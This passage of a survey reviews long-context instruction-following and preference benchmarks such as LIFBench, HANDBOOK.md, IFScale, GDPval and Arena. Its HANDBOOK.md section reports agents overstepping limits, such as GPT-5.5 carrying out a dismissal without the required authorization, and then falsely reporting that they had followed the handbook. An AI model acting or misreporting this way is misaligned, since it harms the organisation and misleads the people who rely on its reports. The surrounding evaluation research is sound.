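1. **Wording.** GPT-4 and Claude rephrased each instruction more than 40 times. A program grouped the versions by similarity, and the team kept a usable one from each group, for 5 to 12 wordings per task.
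2. **Variables.** Each instruction has blanks with five or six possible fillings, such as the position of the item to return. For the question of whether a sentence is key, one filling makes the model answer "apple" for yes and "banana" for no, and another makes it answer "False" for yes and "True" for no.
3. **Length.** The text has one of six lengths, from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

For example, the task of returning one list item has 5 wordings, 6 fillings and 6 lengths, for a total of 180 requests. LIFBench repeats the same wordings and types of filling at every length, so the instruction stays nearly fixed while the input grows. L-Eval couldn't do this because it had different questions for short and long inputs.

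### LIFBench's scoring

For each task, the team wrote a rubric of two to five points that a program can check. Each point *s* has a weight *w*ₛ, which is higher if the point is harder to meet or takes more steps to check. If a model's responses average *f*ₛ out of *w*ₛ on that point, its score on task *t* is

$$\mathrm{score}_t = \frac{\sum_s f_s}{\sum_s w_s}$$

The overall score is the average of the task scores, weighted by each task's total points *W*ₜ:

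$$\mathrm{overall} = \frac{\sum_t W_t \cdot \mathrm{score}_t}{\sum_t W_t}$$

The task of returning several list items is worth 10 points. The next table shows how the rubric would score two imaginary models. Model A always uses the required format but often returns the wrong items, while Model B always returns the right items but never in the required format.

| Point | Weight | Model A | Model B |
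|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct order | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct number of items | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct items | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Score | 10 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

Model B would have scored zero under LooGLE's scoring of names in JSON. LIFBench's program tries to recover the content of a badly formatted response, so a formatting mistake loses only the points for format. The points also show which mistake each model made.

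The program gives partial credit for format too. One check for JSON is worth four points:

1. One point if the response has enough braces, quotation marks and colons.
2. Two points if the whole response is valid JSON, or one if only the part between the braces is.
3. One point if the names and values inside have the right form.

A response that opens with "Here is the answer:" and then gives perfect JSON scores 3 out of 4.

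Format accounts for only 26 of the 99 points across the rubrics. Most of the others depend on finding, counting or ordering the right things in the text, so LIFBench's overall score still mixes comprehension with instruction following. The weights are also judgment calls, and different weights could reverse the order of models with similar scores.

LIFBench measures stability separately, as the standard deviation of a model's scores on a task divided by their mean:

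$$\mathrm{IFS} = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{y}}$$

Lower values mean greater stability. On the task of returning one list item, the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.983, 0.979, 0.892, 0.875, 0.742 and 0.358 as the text grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Dividing the standard deviation of these scores, 0.215, by their mean, 0.805, gives a value of 0.27. GPT-4o's scores ranged only from 0.942 to 0.783, and its value was 0.07. The measure is meaningful only alongside the scores, because a model that scored 0.2 at every length would appear perfectly stable.

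### What changed as the text grew

In the original tests, GPT-4o had the highest overall score of 20 models, 0.758, followed by GPT-4 with 0.738. The chat version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.694, but the base version scored only 0.422. InternLM2.5-7B, a chat model with a tenth as many parameters, scored higher than the base version, at 0.523. Training models to respond to requests evidently raises their scores a great deal, as we would expect if the test measures instruction following.

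For 19 of the 20 models, scores varied more with the length of the text than with the wording of the instruction. The next table breaks down the effect for three models. "Recognition" is LIFBench's name for picking out the right elements of the input.

| Model | Overall, 4k → 128k tokens | Format, 4k → 128k | Recognition, 4k → 128k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.776 → 0.666 | 0.683 → 0.693 | 0.896 → 0.520 |
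| GPT-4 | 0.859 → 0.561 | 0.786 → 0.719 | 0.900 → 0.257 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat version | 0.814 → 0.353 | 0.793 → 0.625 | 0.831 → 0.193 |

GPT-4 used the right format almost as often with the longest texts as with the shortest, but it became much worse at picking out the right elements. The same was true of most of the 20 models, including small ones. So long inputs mainly damaged comprehension here. On this evidence, adding simple formatting rules to the 2023 suites would have revealed little beyond what a good retrieval test already did.

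This conclusion may depend on where the instruction appears. LIFBench puts it after the text, so the model reads the formatting rule just before it starts to write. The model could be much more likely to miss a rule that comes before 100,000 tokens of text, or in the middle of them.

Llama is also a partial exception. Its format score held at about 0.79 up to 64,000 tokens, then fell to 0.625 at 128,000. The chat version's overall lead over the base version also shrank, from 0.25 points at 32,000 tokens to 0.04 at 128,000. At that length, the chat version may have been failing at the task so badly that its chat training no longer helped.

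These models all date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The tasks are also artificial. Few people need to find the item at position 8 in a list of random identifiers, and the essays in the OneDoc scenario are unrelated to each other. Artificial texts make it easy to vary one thing at a time, but a model that does well on them could still struggle with a contract or a policy manual.

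### Instructions inside a company handbook

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests models on realistic office work, with the rules given in a long document. The 65 tasks take place in ten fictional companies and cover finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The researchers work for Surge AI, a company that develops benchmarks and training environments for AI.

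Each task gives an AI agent access to a company's files, email and other services, usually including the messaging program Slack. The request is short (a median of 53 words) and may be little more than an instruction to handle the day's unread email according to a handbook. The handbook is a PDF, Word or HTML file of 20 to 124 pages, or about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. The agent has to find it, read it and apply its rules over an average of 30 tool calls, such as opening a file or sending a message.

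Experts wrote ten basic handbooks from real company policies. Each task uses a different version, with changes to details such as who may approve a payment or how long a medical test stays valid. An agent that relies on a policy it has seen elsewhere will therefore get some rules wrong.

One task at a fictional university asks the agent to schedule exit interviews for departing employees. The agent has to:

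1. work out from the 41-page handbook and the list of offboarding tickets who needs an interview
2. take account of an email in which the handbook's author changes the procedure
3. respect the times that the employees said they were available
4. find free slots in a calendar that already holds 283 events

A program then checks whether the right interviews are at the right times, and whether the calendar holds exactly 286 events. If the agent has scheduled a fourth interview or deleted an old meeting, the total will be wrong. The program also checks that the agent hasn't changed the emails, the tickets or the employees' records.

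The benchmark has 824 of these criteria, an average of 12.7 per task. 592 check that the agent did what it should, and the other 232, or 28 percent, check that it did nothing forbidden. Neither LIFBench nor the 2023 suites check for forbidden actions, since the models they test only write responses. In some HANDBOOK.md tasks, the agent should stop and tell the responsible person instead of completing the request.

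### Strict grading and newer models

Agents attempted each task four times, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, passed 36.2 percent of attempts. The next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5 percent, and most of the 30 configurations passed less than 14 percent.

A strict rule turns a few mistakes into a low score. If an agent meets each of *n* criteria with probability *q*, and its failures are independent, it passes with probability

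$$P(\text{pass}) = q^{\,n}$$

With 12.7 criteria, an agent that meets 92 percent of them would pass only about 35 percent of attempts. When Panavas and colleagues recalculated the scores to allow one failed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning rose from 21.9 to about 46 percent, and GPT-5.5 from 21.5 to about 32 percent.

Forgiving one failure makes sense if the agent gave a file the wrong name, but not if it paid an invoice without approval. Panavas and colleagues defend the strict rule because the missed criterion is often a safeguard, such as required approval. The difference between the two scores still matters for instruction following. About 31 percent of Opus's failed attempts missed only one criterion, compared with about 13 percent of GPT-5.5's.

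Newer models do considerably better. The table compares each developer's best HANDBOOK.md score in July with its best in November 2026 on the web page for *DAYJOB*, another Surge AI benchmark.

| Developer | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 36.2% | Claude Opus 5.5, 52.3% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 15.8% | Grok 4.7, 44% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 11.2% | Gemini 4 Argon, 36.6% |

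With 65 tasks, each score has a standard error of roughly three to six points, so the improvements are real, but many differences between models with similar scores may be noise. Surge AI has published the tasks, the handbooks and the grading programs. The modified handbooks protect against models remembering the original ten, but not against training on the published tasks. No human scores are available, so it is unclear how often a careful employee would meet all the criteria.

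### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Panavas and colleagues read the records of failed attempts and describe four recurring failures. They give examples but no counts, so the paper doesn't show which failures are more common.

In one task, a vice president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately, but the handbook requires written authorization from one of two other people. GPT-5.5 followed the email and carried out the dismissal in all three attempts the researchers examined. It filed the ticket, asked for the employee's access to be revoked and announced the departure on Slack. In one attempt, it searched for the authorization, found none and still went ahead.

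Another handbook requires a manager's approval for items over $5,000. A junior analyst had posted a message approving his own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 found the message and looked up who had posted it, but then ignored the result, mistook the analyst for the company's finance controller, and cleared the expense.

A pharmacy's handbook forbids sending an insurer any laboratory result more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent one that was a day too old. It never opened the file or checked the date, which was in the file's name.

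In nearly every failed attempt, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Gemini, for example, wrote that it had processed the pharmacy case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure."

The dismissal is the clearest evidence in any of these benchmarks that a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. GPT-5.5 evidently found and understood the rule, because it looked for the authorization that the rule required. It could probably have correctly answered a question about who may authorize a dismissal. LongAlign's first criticism implies that a comprehension test will miss this kind of failure, though the failure here involves actions, not the form of a written response.

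The other cases are less clear. Opus mixed up two people, which is an error of comprehension or memory. Gemini may not have thought about the date at all. Panavas and colleagues conclude that a handbook influences an agent less as the agent takes more steps and reads more messages. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving agents only the relevant sections or by shortening the task. The agents also had to use spreadsheets, calendars and up to 82 tools, so a low score doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the handbook's length.

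The median handbook is only about 15,000 tokens long, shorter than LooGLE's average document in 2023. Surge AI compares the handbooks with the policies in τ-bench, an earlier test of customer-service agents. Those policies are three to five pages long, and each applies to every task in its domain.

The CL-Bench benchmark also puts the rules inside the input but doesn't involve office tools. *Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1,899 tasks in which a model has to apply new rules, procedures or facts from a text, with inputs averaging 10,400 tokens. A task counts as solved only if a model grader finds that the response meets every criterion. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. Models can therefore score low even without tool use, but CL-Bench tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar material as well as whether it follows that material.

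### Instructions that are far away

In LIFBench, the instructions come right before the response, while in HANDBOOK.md they can be dozens of steps back. Tests that move or repeat an instruction help show how much this distance matters.

MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark covered in Kutomanov's survey, tests instruction following in long conversations. A user asks questions about images over up to 20 turns. Between questions, the user adds requirements for all later answers, such as a maximum length or the last character of each sentence, and a program checks whether the answers meet them. Three models met an average of 81 percent of the requirements at the first turn and 64 percent at the twentieth. Some of the drop occurs because more requirements apply at later turns.

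Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. The models could therefore meet many of the requirements they had been missing, and much of the problem was finding or remembering them. LIFBench's results were similar, with the largest drop in picking out the right elements.

SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark, keeps a single constraint in place while a conversation grows to 50 turns. Its constraints come from real conversations and cover style, language and numerical limits, among other things. According to Kutomanov, accuracy fell by more than 11 percent from the first turn to the last with one constraint, and by more than 38 percent with several at once. This is good evidence that compliance with an old instruction gets worse as a conversation grows, although a model rather than a program graded the responses.

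*The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested identical instructions in four positions. Models complied 26 percent of the time when the instruction was part of a tool's description and 65 percent when the prompt repeated it. But the instruction's content mattered about four times as much as its position, so some instructions are hard to enforce in any position.

*AGENTIF* (2025) tests long instructions with prompts from real AI agents, which average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints. Models rarely followed the longest prompts perfectly. But longer prompts usually have more constraints, and strict grading requires a model to meet all of them, so scores would fall even if length did not make any single constraint harder to follow.

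*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested the number of rules and the length of the input in separate experiments. One increased the number of rules from 10 to 160, and another increased the input from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. The length experiment tested whether models could recall facts, whether they went along with false premises and whether they made up facts that the text didn't contain, but not whether they followed rules. Recall stayed accurate up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply, and near their limits some models refused to answer most questions. Showing whether models stop following rules at the same length at which they stop recalling facts would require placing the same rules before increasingly long documents.

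### Many instructions at once

Estimates of how many instructions a model can follow range from about 15 to several thousand. Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "instruction" and "success".

The 2025 paper *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced IFScale, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68 percent of the words when given all 500. A year later, Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, described a repeat of the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. It found that the newer models included all 500 words, and that GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words in lists of up to about 5,000.

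Eliav's results seem to contradict this. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, received lists of rules about word and paragraph counts, required and forbidden words, and exact opening and closing text. With 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed all of them.

The two results are compatible because Eliav counted perfect responses while Arize counted words. A model that follows 95 percent of 80 rules will produce a perfect response less than 2 percent of the time:

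$$0.95^{80} \approx 0.017$$

By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5 would almost never have produced a perfect response when asked to include 5,000 words, since 99 percent compliance means leaving out 50 of them. Eliav's rules are also more varied. A length limit can conflict with almost any other rule, while including one word in a report seldom makes it harder to include another.

Other tests found limits with far fewer instructions. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), compliance fell for nearly all models when a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Kutomanov tried to measure the limit with the simplest possible instruction, a rule for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle up to 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly. Kutomanov varied the length of the text separately from the number of rules, but the model had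 to reproduce the whole text, so a longer input also meant a longer response.

The number of instructions alone can predict difficulty well. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), models received up to ten of IFEval's constraints at once. A simple statistical model based only on the number of constraints predicted how often responses would meet all of them, with an error of about 10 percent, even for combinations that weren't used to fit it.

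The same research shows why it is worth checking responses with a program. According to Kutomanov, 65.7 percent of responses followed all ten instructions when a model graded them, but only 21.3 percent did when a program checked them. Model graders apparently overlook violations that are easy to count, such as a missing keyword or an extra sentence. LongBench-Chat's grader might therefore miss many failures of this kind even if its prompt told it to look for them.

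### What a program can't check

Programs can count words but can't tell whether a summary suits a reader with no technical background. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) lists 24 instructions, such as writing in lower case or including a "Summary" line. Its experiments leave out the two that would require a model grader, which ask for exactly one analogy and for a counterargument. The LIFBench team also acknowledges that its tasks cover constraints on meaning poorly. HANDBOOK.md partly avoids the problem by checking what the agent did, such as whether it sent an email, but this works only for requests that leave such a trace.

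Constraints that a program can check are also easy to train for. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that most models had become good at the small set of constraints in common benchmarks but did poorly on 58 new ones. A high score may therefore reflect training on those constraints rather than a general ability to follow instructions.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIFT* that rewarding a model for meeting simple constraints can make its responses worse, because the model may neglect the main task. Their benchmark asks for a document on a given topic, with an outline and constraints that apply only to certain sections. It scores both the document's content and its compliance with the constraints, using programs for some checks and a model grader for others. Models trained on data similar to the benchmark's were much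 less likely to sacrifice content than models trained on an older set of constraints.

*ComplexIF* (November 2026) also combines the two methods. Programs check the tasks that have explicit format rules, and a model grades the tasks that have instructions about meaning. However, its tasks are conversations rather than requests about long documents.

A response that meets every constraint may still not be what people want. When Arize asked for reports containing thousands of specified words, GPT-5.5 sometimes replied that it couldn't fit 4,000 exact terms into a coherent report. IFScale counts that reply as a failure to follow instructions, though many readers would probably prefer it to the requested report.

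## Human preference among answers to long queries

A response can describe the document accurately and meet every constraint, yet people may still prefer another. Suppose a baker has an 80-page lease for a new shop and asks two models to tell her, in at most 200 words, what she should know before signing. Model A lists the rent, deposit, lease length and renewal terms in the order they appear. Model B starts with a clause that lets the landlord end the lease on 90 days' notice, points out that she could lose the money she spends installing ovens, and warns that two clauses conflict on who pays for repairs.

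Both summaries are accurate and short enough to pass a fact check and a word count, but preference between them depends on the reader. The baker would probably prefer B for its choice of points and its caution. A property manager who reads 30 leases a week might prefer A because it covers the standard points in a predictable order.

Several projects measure preference on inputs longer than a typical chat message. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* describes a separate ranking for long queries, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records the March 2026 launch of Document Arena, for uploaded PDFs. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare finished pieces of work. LongReward and LongRM use models to predict which response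 is better.

| Measure | Length of input | Who judges, and whether they read the input | Who wrote the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's long queries | More than 500 tokens | The user who asked; nobody checks what they read | Users |
| Document Arena | Not announced | The user who uploaded the PDF; nobody checks what they read | Users |
| GDPval | 0 to 38 files per task, median 1 | Professionals, who had the files and took over an hour per comparison | Professionals, based on their own work |
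| LongReward | Probably 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, as in LongAlign | A language model | A language model |
| Long-RewardBench, the test for LongRM | Up to 128,000 tokens | Automatic metrics decide which response is better | Taken from existing datasets |

No row combines long inputs, requests from users and judges who are known to have read the text.

### Votes from the public

Arena's "long" queries start at about 375 words, roughly a fiftieth of the average LooGLE document. They made up about 10 percent of all prompts when Arena described the category. A prompt containing a whole novel would also count, but Arena doesn't report how many queries are near that length.

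Arena also found that the rankings from its categories were all fairly similar, and that the ranking for prompts with detailed instructions was the closest to the overall one. This may be because voters reward instruction following on every kind of prompt, or because strong models are strong at most things.

Document Arena is much closer to LongBench's subject. Its users upload their own PDFs to summarize them, extract insights or ask questions, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026). CodeSOTA's *Live Arena*, a page on a site that tracks AI leaderboards, put Claude Opus 4.6 first with a rating of 1524, based on 4,336 comparisons, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1491 and GPT-5.4 at 1483.

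These are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two models have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the first should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_a-R_b)/400}}$$

A lead of 41 points means Claude Opus 4.6 should win about 56 percent of its comparisons with GPT-5.4. With over 4,000 votes, the standard error of a model's overall win rate is below one percentage point. LongBench-Chat has only 50 queries, so its results are much less precise.

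It is harder to say how well these voters know their documents. Someone who uploads their own report can spot a mistake at once. But people also upload documents to avoid reading them, and their votes may reflect only how the two responses look.

In March 2026, Arena also began turning 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Arena found that these votes involved longer queries and more instruction following than its other votes, but had two new biases. Users favored the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now adjusts its ratings for both. The second bias could partly be a real preference, since a response that continues in the same style may be easier to use.

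### Professionals with the source files

To address the problem of unread documents, GDPval pays experts to look at them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and source files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional.

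Each comparison took over an hour on average. With nine comparisons per task, Patwardhan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because models' answers have recognizable features. For example, Grok's answers occasionally included its name.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of 2025 in this test, matched or beat the human's work 47.6 percent of the time. Its strength was appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, including careful instruction following. So even experts who had the sources gave first place to a model whose main advantage was presentation. Their ranking may still be reasonable, because a client may have good reason to reject an ugly slide deck.

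The experts also wrote down why they preferred one piece of work over another, which can't be learned from L-Eval's win rates. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, especially the formatting, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

A second group of experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human's. They considered about 29 percent of it bad or catastrophic. In about 23 percent of cases, they disagreed with the first expert and thought GPT-5's work was better. In nearly half, they found GPT-5's work usable but the human's better. A test of whether the work was acceptable would not have shown that the human's was better in those cases.

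GDPval provides limited evidence about long inputs. About a third of the tasks have no source file, and some files are images, audio or video. Patwardhan and colleagues report the number of files but not their length, so readers can't tell from the results whether preferences change as the sources get longer.

The requests are also unusually complete: graders considered 89 percent of them well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Ordinary users with long documents may well write prompts like the shortened ones.

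### Models that predict preference

Expert time is expensive, so several groups have trained or prompted models to compare answers instead. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with their experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge GDPval tasks, giving it the source material and a list of grading criteria. It and two other models agreed with one another 72 to 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than GDPval's experts did. The models are fairly consistent, but they could share a bias that an expert wouldn't have, such as favoring long answers.

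Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further with LongReward, a method in which a model scores each response from 0 to 10 on helpfulness, logic, faithfulness to the text and completeness. Liu and colleagues describe these as qualities that people value. The method assumes that the four scores together reflect what people want, and two of its developers did the only human check described above.

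LongRM trains the grader itself. Models often judge badly when the input is very long, so Tang and colleagues obtained their training verdicts from short extracts:

1. They picked out the parts of a long text that mattered for judging the responses.
2. A strong model compared the responses using only those parts.
3. They put the discarded text back and trained a smaller model to reach the same verdict from the full input.

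The second stage trained the model to give explanations that matched its verdicts. With this training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved from 31.3 to 43.9 percent on Long-RewardBench, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40.9. Random choices would score 37.5, so the trained model was still not a reliable judge. Much of its improvement may come from learning to state a verdict in the required form.

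The extracts would also make human grading less work, because the baker could compare two claims about the repair clauses after reading only those clauses. But extracts are a poor way to judge what a summary has left out. If nobody extracts the landlord's right to end the lease, a judge has no reason to penalize a summary that omits it.

A more basic limitation is that LongRM's training relied largely on other models' judgments, and its test doesn't measure what readers prefer either. SciArena, from the research institute Ai2, uses human votes instead. Researchers submit scientific questions and vote on pairs of responses, and a companion benchmark tests whether model graders predict those votes. Similar votes on answers about long documents, from people who had read the documents, would be a better test for LongRM.

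### Fluent errors

A 50,000-word document takes over three hours to read, and few people will do that to cast one vote. Suppose a third model tells the baker that she can leave her lease after three years, but omits the condition that she must never have paid late. If she hasn't read the clause, she may well prefer this answer to an accurate one, because leaving out the condition makes it clearer and more reassuring.

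A simple calculation shows how often a voter needs to notice such an error. Let *d* be the probability that the voter notices it and therefore rejects the response. Let *s* be the probability that the voter prefers the same response for its style when the error goes unnoticed. The response with the error then wins with probability

$$P(\text{error wins}) = (1-d)\,s$$

If *s* is 0.7 and voters notice the error one time in five, the wrong response wins 56 percent of the votes. They would have to notice it about 29 percent of the time for the accurate response to tie. More votes don't help, because they only make the estimate of 56 percent more precise.

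Errors of this kind can be hard to find even for someone looking for them. Chen and colleagues checked seven training datasets for *LongForge* and found that 23.3 percent of the reasoning steps didn't follow from the evidence or the earlier steps. Only 43.8 percent of the examples had no such steps. The checking program read each document in small pieces and needed about 100 model calls per example, far more effort than a voter will make.

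A confident summary of completed work can mislead in the same way. The agents that Panavas and colleagues tested usually claimed to have followed the handbook even when they had broken its rules, so someone who read only the final reports before voting would have had little reason to prefer an honest one.

### Length and style in votes

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives some idea of how strongly voters respond to length. Showdown works much like Arena, but the comparisons appear during users' ordinary conversations. Responses won 20 percent of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response, and 67 percent when they were 2,000 tokens longer.

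Longer responses may have won partly because they were better, or because stronger models write more. To separate a model's strength from its style, Scale AI estimated both at once. If model 1 has strength *β*₁ and model 2 has strength *β*₂, the probability that a user prefers model 1's response is

$$P = \sigma\left(\beta_1-\beta_2+\gamma_1 x_1+\gamma_2 x_2+\gamma_3 x_3\right)$$

Here *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. The *x* terms are the differences between the two responses in length, amount of formatting and loading time, and the *γ* terms measure how much each difference affects the votes. The report's full formula also accounts for any advantage that the model already in the conversation has. Ranking models by *β* removes the estimated effect of style.

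The adjustment moved several models a long way:

| Model | Rank from raw votes | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |

Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users took the delay as a sign of careful thought.

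LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, had made a similar adjustment for length, headings, bold text and lists. With that adjustment, Llama-3.1-405B rose to third place on hard prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Such adjustments remove the average effect of length, but they don't measure whether 300 extra words about a long document are padding or include the clause that the baker most needed to know about. They also don't account for accuracy, since a false sentence can be as short and plain as a true one. Showdown's prompts are mostly everyday questions, so the effect of length could be larger or smaller when people ask about a 50,000-word report.

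Developers can also train a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Arena that was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Arena then changed its policies and added the publicly released version separately.

Since June 2026, Arena has had a leaderboard for AI agents that relies less on votes. It uses signs such as whether users download an agent's files, ask it to try again or correct it. At first, one of the scores gave credit only when an agent fixed a mistake after a correction, so an agent that made no mistakes earned nothing. Arena changed this in September. These signs can reveal errors that people notice as they use the result, but the baker might not notice the error in her answer until she tries to leave the lease.

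### Preference rankings and LongBench scores

No published study seems to directly compare a human preference ranking with scores from LongBench or a similar suite for the same models on long documents. Human raters for L-Eval and LongBench-Chat scored responses one at a time rather than choosing between them.

Published results for two models allow a rough comparison. On LongBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.5 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4. Showdown's raw votes also put Gemini ahead, but its adjusted ratings put Claude ahead, by 1,075 to 1,060. Preference therefore agrees with the benchmark only if a liking for longer responses counts as preference. Two models are too few to generalize from, and the developers of the two tests may have run the models with different settings.

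Tang and colleagues report a more controlled result, using a model called LongRM instead of people to judge responses. They had another model write two responses to each of 4,000 long prompts, then trained it on the response that LongRM preferred. Its scores on a version of LongBench improved, whereas training on the dataset's original answers lowered them. Graders built for short inputs gave no useful guidance. LongRM evidently prefers responses that help a model do well on LongBench, but this is partly to be expected, since LongRM was developed with automatic metrics as the standard.

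If Arena published the length of each PDF in Document Arena, researchers could rank models on the longest documents alone and compare that ranking with the same models' LongBench Pro scores. Asking voters whether they had read the document would also show whether readers and non-readers prefer different models.
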